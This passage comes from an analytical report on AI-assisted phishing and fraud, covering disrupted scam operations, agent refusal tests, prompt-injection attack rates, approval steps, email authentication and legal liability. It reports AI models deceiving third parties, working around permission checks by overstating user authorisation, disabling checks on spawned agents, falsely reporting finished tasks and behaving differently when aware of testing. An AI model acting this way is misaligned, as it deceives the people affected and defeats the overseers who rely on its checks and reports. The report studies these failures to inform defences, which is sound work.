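OpenAI estimates that the scheme probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but the evidence comes mainly from what the scammers typed. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI gives this as $12,000 in a caption, but it was about $1,200 at the exchange rate of early 2026. OpenAI also thinks that the targeted advertisements played a large part in attracting victims, so the AI receptionist explains only part of the scheme's success.

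Fraudsters can also automate the search for victims. Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* (2026) reconstructs a cryptocurrency fraud from a server that the operator had left open to the internet. The server held about 885,000 phone numbers, and a program tested which ones belonged to customers of a cryptocurrency exchange. It confirmed 43,066 accounts from 316,002 German numbers. The operator used AI coding assistants to help clean the lists, run the checks and build other parts of the system. A target would get an email about an invented support case, then a call from somebody who knew the case number.

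One of the phishing panels recorded only six emails in about two weeks. Rapid7 takes the low number as a sign that people handled the calls one at a time, but it found no call logs, and the server also held software for automatic dialling.

### The closest cases to a campaign run by an agent

One automated scheme sold companionship rather than stealing passwords. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese app studio used Claude models to play members of more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Users who had used up their message allowance had to buy coins to keep writing. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 fake members talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages. Matching that output would have taken about 117 people, each typing a message every 30 seconds for 12 hours a day, every day.

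The studio still needed people. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to gig workers, who made live video calls and followed users on social media to make the apps seem genuine. Another company's model suggested three replies at a time, and the worker tapped one.

Claude held its conversations without a person approving each message, but the studio set the prices, recruited the workers and hid the scheme from the app stores. The conversations with invented members began only after someone installed an app, and they followed a fixed sequence of stages that the studio had written. By the definition of an agent used here, this is a very large case of partial automation.

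It was also hard to detect from inside a chat, because the instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app and the payments happened elsewhere. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but continued.

The clearest example of AI running a phishing campaign was espionage. Anthropic describes a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. It says the group built AI workflows to choose and register domains, set up servers, send phishing emails and watch for victims who fell for them. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took email from at least eight. A spy service can spend heavily on a few valuable victims, so the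 campaign's success doesn't show that the same method would be profitable for ordinary fraudsters.

There is very little public evidence of an agent finding the victims of a fraud, persuading them and collecting the money. The agents in Google's May update were hacking tools, which a group with suspected links to China used against a Japanese technology firm. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal seeking money, but login details can be stolen without sending anyone a deceptive message. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced a shift towards autonomous attacks, but it was also promoting Google's own AI defence product.

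The shortage of cases could mean that such fraud is rare or that nobody can see it. A gang that runs an open model on its own hardware leaves no record with OpenAI or Anthropic. But these companies look for novel cases, and Anthropic describes its examples as the most notable it has found, not as typical. An agent that ran a bank fraud from start to finish would surely have counted as notable. Anthropic's cases end in August 2026, however, so things may have changed since then.

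### What a fraud complaint can reveal

In 2025 the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $900 million, according to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026). Those losses were less than 5% of the more than $20 billion reported to IC3 that year. They averaged roughly $40,000 per complaint, compared with about $123,000 for business email compromise, though some complaints may belong to both groups.

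A victim's complaint can show how much money was lost, how the fraudster made contact and whom he claimed to be. Sometimes the victim also has good evidence of AI, such as a phone call in which someone begs for money in the voice of a relative who is at home. A well-written email is not such evidence, and even a victim who recognises AI text can't tell whether a human worker or an agent sent it. The $900 million is therefore the loss in cases where somebody noticed or suspected AI, and some of those frauds would have succeeded without it.

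The count could even fall while the use of AI rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100,000 complaints and half involve AI. If victims notice it in 10% of those cases and wrongly suspect it in 2% of the others, the official count is 6,000. A year later, criminals use AI in all 100,000 cases, but it has improved and victims notice it in only 5% of them. The count falls to 5,000 although the use of AI has doubled.

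Many victims never report the fraud, and some may unknowingly report it to a criminal. In another Cambodian operation that OpenAI disrupted, scammers posed as at least six law firms and claimed they could recover money lost to fraud. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their victims. One website connected to the scam imitated IC3, and its button for filing a complaint led to a Telegram account.

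### Sloppier emails or better disguised ones

Security companies disagree about whether AI has made phishing better, and Proofpoint has published both views. Its December post calls 2026 the year of "AI slop". Selena Larson, a Proofpoint researcher, had made the same argument at a Dublin conference in November. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that she called the idea that AI automatically improves attackers "marketing nonsense". Her main phishing example was TA4903, a group that used to impersonate American government bodies skilfully. Since it adopted AI, the text of its emails often doesn't match the subject line or attachment, and some emails have no text at all. Its AI-built phishing sites have begun to look alike, which makes them easier to spot.

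In October, however, The Hacker News presented Proofpoint's argument that AI removes the signs filters use to catch fraud. One attacker wrote to more than 30 people who sold property for the same company. Each received a differently worded question about a different listing from a different account, and every conversation ended with an invitation to a video meeting. In one, the invitation came 13 minutes after an enquiry sent at 2:58 a.m. Filters found no repeated text and had no sender history to check.

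The October article lists flawless language among the attackers' gains, but Larson thinks it can make an email less believable because real colleagues make mistakes.

Both accounts could be right about different criminals, since TA4903 evidently doesn't check its emails and the property fraudster was careful. But the evidence for each is incomplete. Investigators can easily attribute an email with an empty body to AI but may mistake a good AI-written email for human work, so a collection of known AI emails will overrepresent bad ones. In the property case, the article's evidence of AI use is the variety of the messages, but a patient person could have written 30 enquiries. The article also doesn't establish that an agent sent them.

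OpenAI's position is closer to Larson's. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that criminals were adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones around it. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that AI has changed the speed of break-ins more than their basic steps. Google sees more change among some North Korean and Iranian groups, which it says now use AI to develop the deception itself and support complex exchanges with targets.

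All of these companies have something to sell, and each sees a different part of the fraud.

| Source | Commercial interest | What it can observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Sell AI models | Requests to their own models | Use of other models, and whether victims paid |
| Google | Sells AI models and security services | Misuse of Gemini, and break-ins its staff investigate | Frauds that involve neither |
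| Proofpoint | Sells email security | Emails sent to its customers | Who or what wrote them, and chats on private apps |
| Rapid7 | Sells security services | One criminal's files | How typical he was |
| FBI | None | What victims report | AI that victims don't notice, and unreported fraud |

OpenAI has an interest in describing AI as a convenience for criminals who would have managed without it. It estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to commit them. The estimate compares the number of uses, not their effects. Someone who checks a suspicious text mainly protects themselves, while a scammer can send one generated message to thousands of people. The estimate also excludes scams that OpenAI doesn't recognise.

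Proofpoint can profit whether or not fraudsters rely heavily on agents. One of its sales brochures puts a 94% rise in email threats in 2025 under a heading about attackers using AI, although the rise alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Larson's view deserves some extra weight because it contradicts this kind of marketing, but her advice that defence stays the same also suits a company that already sells the defences.

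On this evidence, AI has made fraud cheaper and more varied, but how convincing a message is still depends heavily on how much care the criminal takes. The published cases give no reliable estimate of how many more people fall for fraud as a result.

The often-quoted 54% click rate for AI-written phishing, usually given beside 12% for ordinary phishing, doesn't show how far real fraudsters rely on agents. Both numbers match an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, whose paper is also the source of the claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Several companies repeat these figures, but the evidence is still one study of 101 people, none of whom a criminal had targeted.

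## Stopping a message before it is sent or believed

Ben, who owns a bakery, gets an email that appears to come from his accountant, Anna, asking him to pay a £4,800 invoice by Friday. The email could be false in three ways. A fraudster may have told an agent to pose as Anna and give the fraudster's bank details. An outsider may have hijacked Anna's agent and used it to send the same request from her real mailbox. Or Anna may have told her agent to get overdue invoices paid, and the agent may have given her real bank details but invented a court hearing on Monday to hurry Ben up.

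Before the email reaches Ben, the model may refuse to write it, the software around the model may hold it back, the developer may notice it, or Ben's mail provider may reject it. Once it arrives, only Ben can stop it. Most of these safeguards work against only one or two versions of the email.

### What the rules forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid using their models for fraud, which covers phishing. OpenAI's rules for Operator also prohibited impersonation, spam and misleading people about whether they are dealing with an agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes tests based on the company's usage policy. The forbidden uses in these tests include profiling dissidents and inventing networks of citizens to post on real platforms.

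Usage policies are rules for users. They cover the fraudster but not the invented hearing, because Anna asked for nothing improper. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document on how the company wants its models to behave, the model should practically never lie to anyone it interacts with, including third parties. Training doesn't fully achieve this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than the company's recent models to state things it knew to be false when its standing instructions called for it and the harm seemed low.

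### How often agents refuse

Public institutes from eight countries and the European Commission tested how two agents handle fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 156 tasks in each of nine languages. About half of the tasks concerned fraud, including ten that the Kenyan team wrote for the exercise on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. When the user asked for something harmful, an agent passed only if it refused outright. When the user's task was innocent but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, the agent had to ignore the instruction without refusing the task.

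The larger agent passed 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%. On fraud, the two together passed about 35% of the time. In English, they passed about 40% of the time, slightly above the average, but only because of the larger agent.

Agents could also fail by starting a harmful task and then stopping to ask a question, or by refusing innocent work, so the 65% failure rate is not the rate at which they committed fraud. The tools were simulated, and each agent tried each task only once in each language. Some agents noticed the simulation, and one filled in an application with a fake identity while advising responsible use of such exercises. In an earlier joint exercise that used conversations instead of tools, the best pass rates reached 99%. The models and tasks also differed, so the tools may not explain the whole gap.

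In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents real email accounts and let twenty researchers try to misuse them for two weeks. One agent refused to help with email spoofing, which means forging the sender's address. One refusal isn't enough to estimate how often agents would refuse, and in other cases agents in the study obeyed strangers and disclosed sensitive information.

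A refusal may not last. In Symantec's 2025 test, Operator first declined to send the phishing email but later sent it, without asking for proof that the target had agreed. Newer models still have this weakness. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of permission that it can't verify.

Newer models don't always refuse harmful requests more often. Anthropic tested its models on 112 harmful computer tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. It didn't give a separate figure for phishing. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the tasks, while the later Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% (96 tasks). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models compared, and the highest rate of helping with legitimate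 security work. None of these tests included the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

Models can also refuse part of a request. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 helped with the honest parts of a social media campaign but declined to invent posting histories that would make the accounts look independent. In another conversation, it kept refusing to produce a list of invented supporters but described how to make one.

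A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's November results for Claude Mythos 5.2, from an automated audit. In 43% of transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audit wasn't a refusal test, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic published little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

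### Chatbot emails to older volunteers

How much harm a refusal prevents depends partly on how well the email would have worked. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) asked six chatbots for phishing messages aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with one or more of the four kinds of request tested.

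The researchers then sent 268 chatbot-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, with each person receiving one to three. Twelve volunteers (11%, 95% interval 6% to 18%) clicked a link, and 4.5% of the emails led to a click.

| Model that wrote the emails | Emails | Clicks | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 | 8.8% | 4% to 16% |
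| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% | 1% to 10% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| GPT | 33 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 10% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% | 1% to 22% |

The counts for the five models add up to 269, one more than the published total. The emails also differed in content, so the differences in the table may be due as much to the stories in the emails as to the models that wrote them.

The paper describes the twelve people as "compromised", but they had only opened a page that explained the study. The study had no comparison group that received emails written by human fraudsters, so it can't show that chatbots make phishing more dangerous for older people. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails. Heiding and Lermen think this made them more cautious, which is plausible, but it could also have made them more willing to open unfamiliar emails.

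### Instructions hidden in incoming mail

To resist hijacking, Anna's agent has to ignore the outsider's instruction and carry on with her task. Developers train models to do this, and some also add probes, which automatically check incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

In tests by Wei and colleagues, planted instructions succeeded against older models in 40% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. The software running the model also mattered. Instructions planted in emails worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 45% of cases when it ran in OpenClaw and in 62.5% when it ran in another program, Nanobot. A developer's figure for a model may therefore not hold for every agent built on it.

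Anthropic reports much better results for Fable 5.1 on a test that the security firm Gray Swan ran using 1,804 attacks from public competitions. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and 24% to 53% of the time against most others.

Attackers who can practise do far better. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each one. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of its attempts succeeded without probes and 12.80% with them. Even with probes, it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, since real attackers rarely know their target so well or get so many attempts.

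In this test, a filter against hacking weakened another safeguard by sending about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

For browser agents, Anthropic combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. This combination, called auto mode, reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64% of attempts to none in 110 scenarios. The attacks were developed against an older model, so an attacker who prepared specifically for auto mode might do better. Heiding and Lermen cite a public challenge, LLMail-Inject, in which participants eventually broke every defence tested for an email assistant.

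### What Anna sees before the email goes out

An approval step would not stop the fraudster, who would approve his own fraud, but it could stop the other two versions. If the screen shows Anna the complete email to Ben, she can see that the bank details aren't hers or that nobody has scheduled a hearing. She needs the actual text and list of recipients because an agent's description of its work can be wrong. Shapira and colleagues describe several cases in which agents reported finishing a task when they had not.

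Showing Anna where the request came from would also help. The prompt "Send payment reminder to Ben?" looks routine, but a note that the new bank details came from an email received this morning would give her a reason to stop.

People approve by habit because approving is nearly always right. In an invented example, Anna is asked to approve 50 emails a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. She sees a harmful one about every 20 working days, and reading the roughly 1,000 others carefully changes nothing. Spending 30 seconds on each email takes 25 minutes a day, so she will be tempted to skip the checking. An agent that asks her only about unusual messages, such as those with new recipients or changed bank details, makes better use of her attention.

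The agent may also fail to ask for confirmation. In OpenAI's tests in January 2025, Operator asked in an average of 92% of risky tasks. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied answered routine emails on their own and passed suspicious ones to their owners, so a planted instruction that looked routine would never reach the owner.

An approval step is more reliable when it is built into the software that sends the email, so that nothing goes out without the user's consent, whatever the model does. The agent must also be unable to switch the step off. During internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It also started other agents with the checks disabled. This behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the company's investigation found that the model was trying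 to finish the user's task and had no separate aim.

Auto mode partly addresses the problem of habit, since a classifier's checks don't get worse with repetition. But a classifier that looks for dangerous actions may not flag an ordinary payment reminder, and it can't determine whether a court hearing exists, while Anna would know at once.

### Limits on recipients and new contacts

A sending limit caps how many people an agent can write to before somebody has to intervene. It doesn't depend on anyone recognising a false message, so it reduces the damage when other safeguards fail.

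Suppose a hijacked agent asks each of the 200 clients of Anna's firm for £4,800, and 3% pay. With no limit on how many people the agent can write to, six clients lose £28,800 in total. If it can write to only 20 people a day and Anna discovers the problem that evening, the expected loss is £2,880. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that a daily limit prevents much less of the loss if nobody notices for a week.

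A limit can also stop a hijacked agent from passing the attack on to other agents. In the earlier example of 200 emails per account, the attack spread if more than 5% of the agents that read them obeyed. With a limit of 20 emails, it spreads only if more than half of them obey, again assuming somebody stops each hijacked account within a day.

The right limit depends on the route. A cap on new contacts hampers a fraudster, because nearly everyone he writes to is a stranger. If each account can contact ten new people a day, he would need 1,000 accounts to reach 10,000 people in a day, though software can help him open them. The same cap doesn't stop a hijacked agent from writing to Anna's existing clients. A cap on unanswered follow-ups would limit an agent that keeps pressing Ben about his invoice.

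Limits on how many new people an agent can contact each day also inconvenience some honest users. With a limit of ten, a householder could still ask three plumbers for quotes, but a charity inviting 300 people to an event would need an exception. Even a low limit can't prevent a fraud that needs only one email.

The software has to enforce the limit outside the agent's control. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit the files containing their own operating instructions, so they could have changed or removed a limit written there.

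### What the developer can see

When an agent uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives the user's instructions, the material the agent has read and the model's tool calls, which can contain the recipients and text of every email. The developer can also compare requests over time and notice an account that sends payment reminders in the names of 40 accountants, even if each reminder looks ordinary.

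Developers use this information during a conversation and afterwards. Anthropic mentions real-time probes, offline monitoring and investigations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, includes blocking safeguards and monitoring among the protections for released models. Heiding and Lermen write that OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks, but they consider such voluntary efforts insufficient and inconsistent between companies.

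Monitoring can also reveal a hijacking that no single user would notice. If the same planted instruction appears in 1,000 customers' mailboxes, the developer can see every copy, while Anna sees only one odd email. The invented hearing is harder to catch because the developer doesn't know whether Anna's firm has gone to court.

Nobody can read all of this material, so companies need software to judge most of it. Seah and colleagues tested two language models as judges of agents' behaviour. One disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. When the judges disagreed with the reviewers, they were usually too lenient. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as benign. Judges built specifically to find fraud may do better, but a person should still check before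 a company closes somebody's account.

A ban ends one account's access to one company's models. The fraudster can try to open another account, switch companies or run an open model on their own hardware, where its developer can't see the requests. The smaller agent in the joint test, which passed only 23% of the time, used a model that anyone can run on their own hardware.

Fraudsters still have to deliver their messages. A mail provider can close an account that sends too many emails or draws complaints, regardless of which model wrote the emails.

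### What Ben's mail provider checks

Sender authentication consists of three connected methods.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a public list of the servers that may send email for a domain. Anna's firm publishes the list, and Ben's mail provider checks whether the server that delivered the email is on it. The check applies to a return address used by mail servers, which Ben normally doesn't see.

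With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the firm's mail server adds a digital signature to each email using a secret key, and Ben's provider checks it with a public key that the firm publishes. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the firm's signing system sent the email and that the signed parts haven't changed since.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the sender address Ben sees. The email passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for the domain in that address. The firm also publishes a policy on whether other providers should deliver failing emails, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

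The table applies the checks to five emails, assuming that the fraudster has set up his own domain correctly.

| Email to Ben | SPF for the visible domain | DKIM for the visible domain | DMARC | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster forges the firm's address | Fail | Fail | Fail | No |
| A fraudster uses a similar domain with one extra letter | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |
| A hijacked agent writes from Anna's mailbox | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |
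| Anna's agent invents a hearing | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |
| Anna sends a correct reminder | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |

Authentication stops only the first of the four false emails, and only if the firm has set its policy to reject emails that fail and Ben's provider follows it. Many firms hesitate to set that policy because legitimate emails can fail too. Forwarding an email can make it fail SPF, and a mailing list that adds a line at the bottom can make it fail DKIM. None of the three methods checks the display name, which may be all that Ben sees on his phone.

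Heiding and Lermen want to go further, with digital identities that let recipients verify a sender and laws requiring identity checks for anyone who buys a domain. Identity checks would make it riskier for the fraudster to buy the similar domain. They wouldn't help against a hijacked agent, which uses the real domain of Anna's firm.

### What a filter can learn from the text

Content filters look for signs of fraud in the email itself. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested four popular language models and found them good at recognising malicious intent, even in emails that weren't obviously phishing. Heiding and Lermen are less optimistic about such filters, and share AI Snake Oil's view that content alone generally can't reveal intent.

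A model can notice that an email combines a password request, a deadline and an unfamiliar link. But a firm might really change banks, and its honest announcement could match a fraudster's word for word.

In the German university study, a commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails. Heiding and Lermen note that attackers can use the same models as defenders and rewrite an email until it passes. A filter built on a language model can also be manipulated by instructions planted in an email. Heiding and Lermen cite work by Figueroa in which hidden text in an email produced false security warnings in Gmail.

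Information from outside the text is often more useful. A provider may know that the sender's domain is a day old, or that Ben has never received email from this address. These signs help identify email from the fraudster's similar domain. For the email from the hijacked agent, the most useful warning would be that the bank details differ from those on earlier invoices, but a filter can detect this only if it has access to those invoices.

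### Agents that identify themselves

The signature that ChatGPT Agent adds to its web requests works much like DKIM, except that a website, not a mail provider, checks it. The website can then limit how many contact forms OpenAI's agents may fill in, or complain to OpenAI when an agent misbehaves.

Having agents sign their requests works best with companies that follow the rules. A fraudster can use an agent that doesn't sign its requests, which leaves the website to guess whether the visitor is a person. A website that refused all unsigned requests would turn away human visitors too.

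A signature also doesn't show whose instruction the agent is following. If a hijacked agent fills in a form for an outsider, its signature is as valid as when it works for Anna. A better system would also identify the user and what the user had authorised. Shapira and colleagues note that a NIST initiative announced in February 2026 treats agent identity, authorisation and security as priorities for new standards. Technical identification is separate from the question of whether Ben should be told that an agent wrote to him.

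### What Ben can do

Staff training often teaches people to look for spelling mistakes, odd addresses and urgent demands. But a language model avoids the spelling mistakes, and a hijacked agent writes from the correct address. According to *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, the same cues that make one person avoid a phishing email also make another fall for it.

Training can still help if it is specific, as the warnings did in the telephone experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues. But a third of the role-players complied even after the strongest warning, so a business shouldn't depend on its staff spotting every deception. A person can catch what software misses, as the maintainer did when he refused the malicious code in the British test, but he was reviewing code and had a reason to be suspicious.

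A fixed procedure relies less on Ben's judgement. Whenever an email changes where he should send money, he rings the sender before paying, however convincing the email is. He uses the number from an old invoice, because a fraudster could put a false one in the email. If Anna answers, she can expose any of the three deceptions. She will also learn if her agent has been hijacked or has started inventing court hearings, and can stop it before it writes to other clients.

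The call has to reach somebody who knows the facts. Replying to the email isn't a second check, because the hijacked agent may answer. Calling has the same problem if Anna's firm has an AI receptionist that takes its information from the same mailbox. An incoming call that confirms the email doesn't verify it either, since the fraudster may have arranged the call and software can imitate a voice.

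Ben also has to know which claims to check. A rule to check any change of bank details catches the fraudster and the outsider but not the invented hearing, because Anna's bank details haven't changed. He would need a second rule, such as ringing whenever an email threatens legal action.

If Ben believes the email and tries to pay, his bank may still block the payment. A retired physician aged 85, who was one of the people who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, told them he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

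The table shows how each safeguard applies to the three routes.

| Safeguard | The user orders the harm | An outsider hijacks the agent | The agent chooses the harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | Often works | Works if the model recognises the planted instruction | Seldom works, because the user's request is honest | Fraud that looks like ordinary business; false claims of permission |
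| Probes and action classifiers | Little help from probes; classifiers may block some actions | Often work | Classifiers may block some actions | Attackers who can practise; routine-looking messages |
| Approval step | No help, because the user approves the fraud | Works if the user reads the message | Works if the user reads the message | Habit; agents that don't ask |
| Sending limits | Slow down each account | Reduce the number of victims | Reduce the number of messages | One message may be enough |
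| Account monitoring and bans | Work on the developer's own servers | May reveal an attack on many users | May reveal a pattern | Models on private hardware; lenient automatic judges |
| Sender authentication | Stops forged addresses, but not similar domains | No help | No help | Confirms the domain, not the message |
| Content filters | Catch some messages | Catch some messages | Seldom work | Honest and false messages can be identical |
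| Signed agent identification | Helps only if the agent signs | Identifies the company, not the outsider | Identifies the company | Fraudsters can leave it out |
| Staff training | Helps some people | Helps less, because the address is real | Helps if the claim seems odd | Convincing messages |
| Second channel | Works | Works | Works if the recipient checks the false claim | Contact details taken from the message; an agent that answers |

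## Who is legally responsible for an agent's message

Nobody can prosecute or sue an AI agent. If one sends Ben a false invoice, he or the police have to find a person or company that is legally responsible for it, and most of the rules they can use predate language models. Those rules work well when somebody ordered the deception, but some fail when nobody did, because they depend on what a person knew or intended.

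### Rules that bind any sender

| Rule | What it forbids | Whom it binds | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wire fraud statute | Schemes to get money or property by lying, using interstate or international communications | Anyone | Intent to defraud |
| US identity fraud statute | Using another person's identifying details in connection with certain other crimes | Anyone | Knowledge |
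| Impersonation rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Falsely posing as a business or government body in commerce, or claiming a connection with one | Anyone within the FTC's reach | None for a breach, knowledge for civil penalties |
| CAN-SPAM Act (US) | Advertising by email with false sender details, a misleading subject line or no way to opt out | Whoever initiates the email, and the business it advertises | Depends on the provision |
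| Telephone Consumer Protection Act (US) | Most calls to mobile phones and homes in an artificial or recorded voice without consent | Whoever makes the call | None, but damages can triple for knowing or wilful breaches |
| ePrivacy Directive (EU) | Marketing to individuals by email or automated call without prior consent | The marketer, through national law | Depends on national law |

In the United States, the scheme itself is the crime in wire fraud, so a prosecutor can bring charges even if no victim paid. England's Fraud Act 2006 requires that a person dishonestly make a false statement, knowing that it is or might be untrue, and intend to gain something or cause a loss.

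The FTC's impersonation rule took effect in April 2024. It covers a fraudster who poses as someone's bank, but not one who poses as their sister. The FTC proposed that year to cover impersonation of individuals and to make suppliers liable if they had reason to know that customers would use their products for impersonation, but the rule it adopted includes neither provision.

CAN-SPAM has no minimum number of emails, so a single advertising email can violate it. It doesn't require senders to get consent in advance, and it covers only email whose main purpose is commercial, which excludes AI Village's thank-you notes. Several parties can "initiate" the same email. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US appeals court found that Power Ventures, its users and Facebook had all initiated the promotional emails. The Act exempts firms that merely carry messages, but only if another person chose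 the recipients or supplied their addresses. When an agent rather than a person picks the recipients, the company running the agent may be unable to use the exemption. Recipients can't sue under the Act.

Recipients can sue over unlawful phone calls for $500 each, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. A thousand calls could cost between $500,000 and $1.5 million. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the statute. Courts have not had to follow the FCC's reading since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, though this reading fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial". Separate rules forbid faking a caller ID to defraud or cause harm. The FCC fined Steven Kramer $6 million under those rules for the fake Biden calls, although a jury later acquitted him of state criminal charges.

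Europe is stricter about marketing. A business generally needs an individual's consent before sending them marketing emails, unless it is offering an existing customer something similar to an earlier purchase. Protection for companies that receive such emails varies by country. The directive also bans marketing emails that conceal on whose behalf they were sent, so an agent that sells under an invented publicist's name could break this rule too.

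### When the recipient must hear that it is AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), they must be told clearly and no later than the first interaction, unless it is already obvious. A provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. This is usually the company behind the agent, even if another company trained the model.

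A householder who uses an agent for private errands isn't a "deployer" under the Act and has no duty to label anything. The plumber should still learn that an agent is writing, because the provider's duty covers everyone who interacts with the system, regardless of who uses it. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, confirms that agents must identify themselves to third parties as well as users. Most of the products that Staufer and colleagues reviewed before the rule applied had no documented practice of doing this. It is less clear whether an agent "interacts directly" with the plumber when the householder has approved every word.

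Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, pictures and sound. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Article 50 largely kept its August date, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, as the European Commission (2026) announced. The marking duty now covers both old and new systems. A mark that only software can read won't warn Ben unless his email program checks for it.

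Deployers must also label deepfakes, which would include a cloned voice, and AI-written text published to inform the public. The text doesn't need a label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, so a site like The Wire by Acutus would have to show more than an automated review to qualify for this exemption. A private phishing email doesn't count as published text. Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Article means.

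The United States has no general equivalent. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids misleading people about a bot's artificial identity, but only when the aim is to deceive them about the message's content to make a sale or influence a vote. Its definition of "online" covers public-facing websites and apps, so the law may not apply to private email. Utah's 2024 law, amended in 2025, requires businesses to disclose that they use generative AI when a consumer clearly asks. A 2025 Maine law goes further for chatbots used in trade, requiring a notice whenever a reasonable consumer might mistake the chatbot for a human.

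*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes state law as unsettled. Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive AI law in 2024, then repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one. As of August 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on agents. The AI AGENT Act, which would require companies offering agents to register with the FTC, was only a discussion draft.

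### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American case about agents that don't identify themselves is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over Comet, which can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon wanted Comet to send a user-agent string, a short text that would identify the agent and let Amazon block it. Perplexity declined, and Amazon sued in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that Amazon called the failure to identify the agent a form of computer fraud. A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and issued a temporary ban.

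On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. The federal anti-hacking statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that an agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Comet runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers reply with directions but never contact Amazon's. On those facts, the judges found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. They also applied the rule that courts should read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers accomplices.

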